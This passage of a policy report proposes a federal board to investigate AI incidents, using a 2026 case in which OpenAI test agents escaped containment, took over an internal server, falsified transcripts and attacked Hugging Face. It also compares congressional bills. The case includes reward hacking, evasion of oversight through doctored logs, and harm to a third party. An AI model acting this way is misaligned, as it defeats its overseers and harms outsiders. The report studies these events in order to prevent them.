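| Nuclear laws that meet world standards and apply new rules to old reactors | Mostly done. The NRA can require existing reactors to meet new standards |
| Independent commissions to study unresolved problems, such as decommissioning and spent fuel | Not done |

The record is weaker than the table suggests, because the Diet passed the law creating the NRA about two weeks before NAIIC reported. The same law let the regulator apply new standards to old reactors. The two recommendations with the best results therefore described reforms already under way.

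The Diet did least about the recommendations that concerned its own work. It never adopted the plan NAIIC had asked for. The Cabinet has to report to the Diet every year on what the government has done in response to NAIIC, but nobody is responsible for asking the Diet what it has done. The consequences became visible in 2022, when an anti-nuclear group, rather than the parliamentary committee, exposed the NRA staff's private meetings with METI.

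The law that creates a commission could require the legislature to vote publicly on each recommendation by a fixed date. Courts would be unlikely to enforce this requirement, but voters would notice a missed deadline more easily than a debate that never took place. The law should also name someone to track the recommendations after the commission dissolves.

### When the recipient is captured

Investigators who conclude that an industry has captured its regulator usually have to send their recommendations to that regulator. If NAIIC had been able to send its recommendations only to NISA, it would have been asking the agency to stop doing what the power companies wanted.

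American regulators are often slower to act than companies. After the Texas City explosion, the one recommendation still open was addressed to OSHA. *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026) describes a journalism center's analysis, which found that the railroad regulator had acted on five of 81 NTSB recommendations. When EPA loosened its rules on preventing chemical accidents in 2019, a group of states objected that it had ignored the CSB's advice, according to the agency's reply (EPA, 2020).

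A regulator's pattern of refusals is better evidence of capture than inaction alone, since writing a federal rule takes years and an agency may lack the staff or legal authority to act. If a regulator accepts advice about training its own inspectors but rejects whatever would cost the industry money, and its reasons closely follow the industry's comments, outsiders have grounds for suspicion. The regulator should therefore have to list its contacts with companies about each recommendation it refuses.

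The board can also bypass the regulator by sending a recommendation directly to the companies or, after a refusal, to the legislature, as happened with ADS-B In. AI recommendations would normally go directly to the companies at first, since no federal agency licenses frontier models. A law should therefore require developers to answer the board publicly and give reasons for any refusal. Their lawyers may worry that accepting a recommendation looks like admitting fault, but federal courts generally bar plaintiffs from using a company's later safety improvements to prove negligence.

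### Publishing lessons without publishing an attack

A complete account of the Hugging Face attack would include working methods for escaping a container and falsifying a transcript. A board would sometimes have to withhold such details, as OpenAI did with the outside researchers' report, but it should make that decision itself and say what kind of information it has left out.

People who find software flaws often tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period, commonly 90 days. This works when the manufacturer can fix the flaw in that time. A board could treat the security holes in an AI incident the same way. But it shouldn't wait to publish what the agents did, why they did it and which safeguards failed, because a habit learned in training may have no quick fix. A developer doesn't need to see the agents' code to learn that they replaced part of the system that ran their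 commands, and to start keeping a separate record of those commands.

AI models may also read the report, just as the agents in July had read the paper on their test. If a board explained exactly how it caught agents falsifying transcripts, the explanation could end up in the training data of later models and help them avoid detection. Detection methods therefore need more secrecy than descriptions of what went wrong. The board could also mark its reports so that developers can filter them out of training data, though an agent with internet access might still find them.

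Rival developers need the findings most. OpenAI's finding that its training had rewarded attempts to cheat would have interested any company training agents in a similar way, but it didn't come out until August 26. A board could keep a list of contacts at every developer and send them a confidential notice within days. The notice should describe the behavior and its likely cause without revealing the rest of OpenAI's training methods. The board should also publish it after a few weeks, so that smaller developers can use it and the board doesn't get used to keeping secrets with the companies it investigates.

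### Warnings before the final report

The NTSB can make recommendations at any point in an investigation. It issued urgent recommendations about the airspace near Washington about ten months before its final report. An AI board would depend on such early warnings because models are in use for only a short time.

Early explanations can be wrong, as OpenAI's first account of its agents' motive was. An interim warning should therefore recommend steps that make sense under several explanations, such as keeping agents from writing to a shared server. It should also state how confident the investigators are, and if they change their minds, the board should publicly correct the warning.

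The existing deadlines for replies are too long for this purpose. A developer could release a new model within 90 days, and very likely would within 180. Two weeks would be reasonable for an urgent warning, since a company can say by then whether it has cut off a server or needs more time.

### Checking the next model

The lock ring will keep working on every seaplane of that type if mechanics follow the manual. But an AI developer can correct a model's behavior and then lose the correction when it trains the next model. The board would therefore have to close some recommendations separately for each model.

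Testing a fix takes many runs. If a model behaves well in 100 independent runs, the tester can be 95 percent confident only that it misbehaves less than about 3 percent of the time. This limit is roughly three divided by the number of clean runs. OpenAI's July tests involved tens of thousands of agents, so a 3 percent rate could still mean hundreds of agents misbehaving. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean runs.

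Even that could give false comfort, because agents that can communicate, as the agents in July did, are not independent. An agent that behaves well alone may join an attack that others have started. Testers would have to run agents in groups, and vary the tasks in case the new model recognizes the old ones. The developer could do most of this before each release and send the results to the board, which would repeat some of the tests.

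Changes to a model's surroundings are easier to verify than changes to the model itself. An inspector can confirm that agents have no route to the internet, or that an alert reaches somebody with the authority to stop a test. A new model doesn't by itself undo either measure, so the board could close those recommendations with an inspection and occasional return visits. If it asked a company to stop rewarding agents for cheating, it would have to check again each time the company trained a new model.

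## Current proposals for investigating AI incidents

As of early December 2026, the United States has no agency whose job is to find out why an AI incident happened. Members of Congress, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) have questioned OpenAI since the Hugging Face attack, and Congress is considering several bills on dangerous AI models. Most of these bills would make companies report incidents or submit their models for testing, but very few would create an investigator.

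### Who can investigate now

Calls for an official investigation began soon after OpenAI's admission. On July 31, dozens of organizations signed an open letter to Congress, Public Citizen's *Congress Must Investigate the OpenAI–Hugging Face Security Incident* (2026). MacKenzie's *AI Policy Leaders Urge Trump Administration to Investigate OpenAI Security Incident* describes a similar letter asking the administration to investigate, with help from independent auditors, how the breach happened and whether OpenAI's safeguards and reporting were adequate. A safety investigator would ask the same questions, but the government had no such investigator.

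Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (Solender and Curi, 2026) reports that he sent OpenAI 16 questions, with answers due October 1. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) adds that he asked for internal communications and the reasons for its leaders' decisions. His request would cover much of what the researchers from METR and Redwood Research had no permission to examine. But Hawley had already called the company's conduct "reckless", and he asked who is liable when AI goes rogue, so OpenAI has reason to be as guarded with him as with Alabama.

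Congressional committees can issue subpoenas. Johnson (2026) reports in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation* that House Democrats promised at a December 2 hearing to investigate AI companies from January. Committees are good at making executives answer in public, but they employ few engineers, and an investigation can end when its chair loses the post.

The states acted sooner. In an August 3 letter to OpenAI, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and fourteen colleagues cited consumer protection and data privacy laws and asked the company to stop this kind of hacking test until it could show that it could run one responsibly. The letter repeated OpenAI's original explanation that the agents were trying to steal an answer key. The outside researchers rejected that explanation three weeks later. The attorneys general had little choice but to rely on OpenAI's account, since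 they were working from news reports and the company's own statements.

The FTC began its investigation that summer. In October it confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News. Axios reported later that month that the commission had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The FTC is using its power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which is better suited to investigating whether a company misled its customers than whether it misunderstood its own AI agents.

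The European Commission has stronger technical powers. Under the AI Act, it can demand documents from a developer, obtain access to a general-purpose model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Since August 2, 2026, it has also been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the act's exemption for research covers the companies' internal tests, so the first dispute may be about whether the Commission has authority to investigate. Transocean similarly challenged the authority of the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB).

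The White House has set up an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force. According to Hoefer, it announced in October that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and it put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, in charge of designing the process. This could get information to the government quickly, but it is less clear what would happen to a developer that didn't report an incident, or whether anyone outside the government would learn what the reports contained.

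The voluntary federal guidance published that month goes further into causes, but it leaves the investigation to the developer. It recommends that developers reconstruct what their agents did, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the systems. If OpenAI had followed this advice in early July, it would have had to explain, before resuming testing on July 7, how agents took over its internal server.

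*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the task force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. An auditor who already knows a company's systems could be very useful after an incident, but a developer that picks and pays its auditor can also replace it. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups argued that audits must be mandatory and independent.

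### An investigator or a review board

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI have made the clearest proposal for a new investigator. In a Guardian article that Common Dreams quotes, they called for a federal body modeled on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). It would have its own staff and the authority to compel documents and testimony, and it could work with outside experts such as METR. To protect companies, it would open a case only on "clear triggers", keep certain information confidential and have priority over other agencies, so that a company would not face several federal investigations of the same event.

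They would also keep each investigation "bound to the incident". Companies would welcome this limit because it stops investigators from using one accident as an excuse to search everything. But OpenAI could use it to keep investigators away from the training that rewarded cheating, much as a refinery company tried to narrow the CSB's questions after a 2015 explosion. The law would need to define an incident to include earlier events and decisions that may have contributed to it.

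Some members of Congress prefer a review board. In *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the bill on November 18, along with proposals for safeguards on federal agencies' AI agents and for closer coordination between the government's cybersecurity agency and technology companies. A board created by statute would be harder to abolish than the Cyber Safety Review Board, which lost its outside members through a single memo. It would still need subpoena power, which that board lacked, and members with enough time to do the work.

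### The reporting and testing bills

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on June 25, two weeks before the events that led to the attack. The bill would require certain developers to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Secretary of Commerce, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity*. The Commerce Department would decide which models the law covered. PYMNTS adds that Moran thought a separate reporting bill was more likely to win support from both parties than a broad AI law. Supporters of an investigation board could try the same approach.

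U.S. Senator Mark Warner's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* would also improve how the government tracks and handles AI incidents.

Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the more ambitious FRONTIER Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's admission. Its July text gave developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident". Three of the four kinds of incident it listed, including a developer's loss of control over a model, required no injury or damage. If that text had been law, OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack, and perhaps the earlier server takeover.

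But the July text gave the official who received these reports no power to subpoena documents or question anyone. The commerce secretary would have appointed that official without Senate confirmation or a fixed term, and the bill provided no money for the work. A report had to include little more than the date, the reason the incident qualified and whether it involved internal use of the model. The secretary could suspend a model for 45 days, but only after finding an imminent risk of catastrophe on the scale of 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte is not formally a sponsor of the new version.

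Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with two newer proposals. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with some power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

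The difference over internal use matters because the prototype that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had not been released. An approval rule that applied only to releases would not have stopped the test. Evaluators already working at OpenAI might at least have heard about the agents that reached the internet in May. The SAFE AI Act would also require incident reports and impose civil penalties for violations, according to the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Most of the act would take 18 months to take effect.

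The bills also differ on who should do the testing. FRONTIER and MONITOR rely on private verification organizations. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, argues in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that competing private verifiers can keep up with the technology better than fixed rules can. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs, so a government team might work faster and more independently than an industry of assessors built from scratch. The argument for a government team is stronger for accident investigations, because a private verifier that had approved a model would have a reason to play down its failures.

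Another bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). A shutdown might limit the damage from an attack in progress, but officials would still have to find out afterward why the attack began.

### How the proposals compare

The table scores six proposals on the features a safety investigation needs. "Partly" means that a proposal has something related, such as a duty to report without a power to investigate. "Unknown" means that the sources discussed above do not show whether a proposal has the feature. The FRONTIER scores apply to the July text, apart from the use of private verifiers, which is in both versions.

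| Proposal | Trigger | Compulsory powers | Independence | Blame rule | Technical capacity | Duty to answer findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTSB-style body (Arnold and Llerena) | Partly: "clear triggers", not yet defined | Yes: documents and testimony | Unknown: no details on appointment or funding | Partly: some information stays confidential | Yes: its own staff and outside experts | Unknown |
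| Cyber and AI review board bill | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI Incident Reporting Act | Yes, for reports | Partly: mandatory reports, other powers unknown | No: reports go to the commerce secretary | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, for reports: most incidents count without harm | Partly: mandatory reports but no subpoenas | No: the commerce secretary appoints the official in charge | Unknown | Partly: private verifiers, but no money for the regulator | Unknown |
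| MONITOR Act | Unknown | Partly: can refuse to approve a model | No: the regulator is in the Commerce Department | Unknown | Partly: private verifiers | Unknown |
| SAFE AI Act | Partly: incident reports, threshold unknown | Partly: evaluators inside companies, subpoenas unknown | No: the Commerce Department would also test and block models | Unknown, though developers would be liable to third parties | Yes: government evaluators | Unknown |

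Arnold and Llerena's proposal is the strongest on powers and expertise, but it is an outline that leaves open the hardest choices, such as who could dismiss the investigators and whether Alabama could demand their interview notes. A bill has to settle these questions, and each answer will lose it some supporters.

The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most knowledge of what happens inside a company. It would also create a conflict of interest, because the Commerce Department might have to investigate a model that its own evaluators had cleared. The same kind of conflict led Congress to take the NTSB out of the Department of Transportation. The act could still work well alongside a separate investigator, with the Commerce Department evaluators as witnesses.

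Its liability rule could also make engineers more willing to talk, but only if victims could claim damages without proving negligence.

### The Hugging Face attack under three systems

Suppose three kinds of investigation had been available in July 2026. The first is a standing board with powers like the NTSB's and a duty officer who takes calls from victims. The second is a review board of officials and company experts that works part-time and without subpoena power, as the Cyber Safety Review Board did. The third is an enforcement investigation like those the states and the FTC actually began. Day 1 is July 16, when Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose model was behind it.

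On day 1, Hugging Face calls the standing board, which opens a case and tells Hugging Face to keep its logs. The board then orders the frontier developers to preserve their records and say whether any of their agents have recently reached the internet without permission. OpenAI staff had seen an agent do this in late May. An honest answer from OpenAI could have led investigators to the company before it made the connection itself on July 20.

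A copy of the agents' message board from July 17, three days before OpenAI made its own, would leave less doubt about whether agents had altered the board. This assumes that OpenAI's staff had recognized by then which records mattered, and they may not have.

The review board does nothing on day 1, because an official first has to decide that the incident deserves a review. Hugging Face also calls the FBI, as it did in reality. The FBI can start tracing the attack, but it has no suspect, and a criminal gang or a foreign government would seem a more likely source than a test at an AI company.

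**By Day 30, August 14,** the standing board's investigators have been at OpenAI for more than three weeks. They have read the June 27 alert, interviewed the on-call staff and copied the transcripts. They have probably also found that agents falsified some of the transcripts, which the outside researchers discovered in six days, and the board could already be warning other developers. OpenAI may be fighting in court over its training records, in which case the investigators don't have them yet unless the law makes OpenAI hand them over during an appeal.

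Around this time the government announces that the review board will take the case. The homeland security secretary announced the review of the 2023 hack of Microsoft a month after the company disclosed it. The board's members then have to declare their conflicts of interest, which would be severe in an AI case. By late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute had all disclosed serious failures to contain agents, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *LawAI Partners With CSIS Wadhwani AI Center* (2026). An expert from Anthropic or Meta would be judging decisions much like those her own employer had just made.

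Enforcement has moved faster than the review board. On day 19, the fifteen attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records, and Alabama's subpoena is six days away. The state has not yet obtained a transcript through any subpoena, and OpenAI's lawyers have good reason to control what employees tell anyone.

**By day 180, January 11, 2027,** the standing board has published a factual account but probably not its final report, since the CSB and the NTSB usually need longer than this. The investigators could have run the prototype many times under different conditions and found out whether removing the impossible tasks stops the attacks. They might still be retraining smaller models to learn where the behavior came from. OpenAI would have answered any urgent recommendations, if the law required it to.

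The review board is still working. Its Microsoft report came out almost eight months after the review was announced, so a report on OpenAI that took as long would come out in April 2027. It would probably be good on how to isolate a test environment, which security experts understand well. OpenAI cooperated with METR and might cooperate with the board, but it could exclude the same subjects as before, including training.

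By day 180, an enforcement office could have sued OpenAI, settled with it or quietly dropped the case. The strongest argument for enforcement is that a settlement could require OpenAI to change how it runs its tests, which neither board could order. But the office does not have to explain the accident to other developers, and a settlement often leaves most of the evidence unpublished.

The standing board does better in this comparison partly because the example assumes it already had trained staff, computing power and a settled budget. If Congress had created it on the day of the attack, the board would have spent most of its first 180 days hiring people and finding an office.

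### Objections to a new board

A board might not have enough to do. The NTSB investigates more than a thousand aviation accidents a year, while only a few AI incidents have harmed anyone outside the company responsible. The failures that four organizations disclosed within a few weeks of one another weaken this objection, and a board could study near misses between major cases. But this workload doesn't justify an agency of 400 people. A core staff of twenty or thirty, with contracts to call in outside researchers, would be easier to defend. Congress could also give the job to the NTSB, which has the legal powers and the experience, but at first it would usually put plane crashes ahead of AI incidents when dividing its money and attention.

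Others think the government already has the laws it needs. At the December hearing, Representative Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican, pointed to existing laws on hacking, fraud and theft, and wanted to know where they fell short before writing new ones. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy nonprofit, told the committee that the attack and others like it came from human decisions. He said people had designed the test environments and supervised the runs, and the law can hold them to a standard of reasonable care. He urged the FTC to be more aggressive.

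Chilson is right about the human decisions, but nobody can judge whether they were reasonable without first finding out what the people making them knew. A hacking prosecution depends on intent and an FTC case would be about consumers, so neither is likely to explain why hundreds of agents joined an attack.

Overlapping investigations are a problem. OpenAI has received 23 questions from Representative Greg Casar and his colleagues, 16 from Hawley, 16 requests from Alabama, and a subpoena from the FTC. Another investigator would add to these demands, and giving it priority over other federal agencies would not restrict the states. A board could still save the other offices some work by sharing its technical findings.

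National security officials worry that a detailed report on how agents escape and attack could help hostile governments, and that some future incidents will involve models used by the military or intelligence agencies. The White House has already put a Pentagon official in charge of the disclosure process. A board could partly address these concerns with cleared staff and a classified annex. Accident investigators have dealt with the military before, as the NTSB did after the 2025 collision near Washington. If a foreign government stole a model's weights, though, the FBI and the intelligence agencies would reasonably want to lead the investigation.

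Secrecy can also protect the government from embarrassment. If an agency could classify the whole report on its own AI agent's accident, the public might never learn that the accident happened. One safeguard would be to require the board to give congressional committees the complete report and to disclose publicly at least the existence of each investigation.

Burlison also doubted that Congress could keep up with AI. He asked how effective a regulation would be if it took two or three years to develop and the technology looked entirely different by the time the regulation took effect. Progress so far supports his doubt, since none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

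This is a better argument against detailed technical rules than against a board. Legislators can let investigators demand records and question witnesses without predicting what the next model will look like. Slow final reports are a more serious weakness, but a board can publish much of its useful work earlier. Researchers from METR and Redwood published their work four weeks after OpenAI agreed to give them access, and the NTSB issued urgent recommendations within two months of the collision near Washington. Burlison's criticism would be fair if an AI board published nothing for 20 months.

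Finally, some people in the industry may fear, with some reason, that a board would be a first step toward licensing. A bill before the U.S. Senate, from Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would set up a testing program and then require a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. Supporters of licensing might naturally use a board's reports to argue for it.

The CSB's history suggests that investigations need not lead to licensing. The CSB has investigated accidents for almost three decades, and the federal government still does not license chemical plants in general. The CSB's reports have led to many narrower changes, such as replacing a dangerous type of drum. An AI board's findings could also help opponents of licensing, for instance by showing that an incident came from a badly isolated server that no license would have covered. Even if Congress forbade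 the board to approve or block models, a later Congress could still read the board's reports and decide that licenses were needed.
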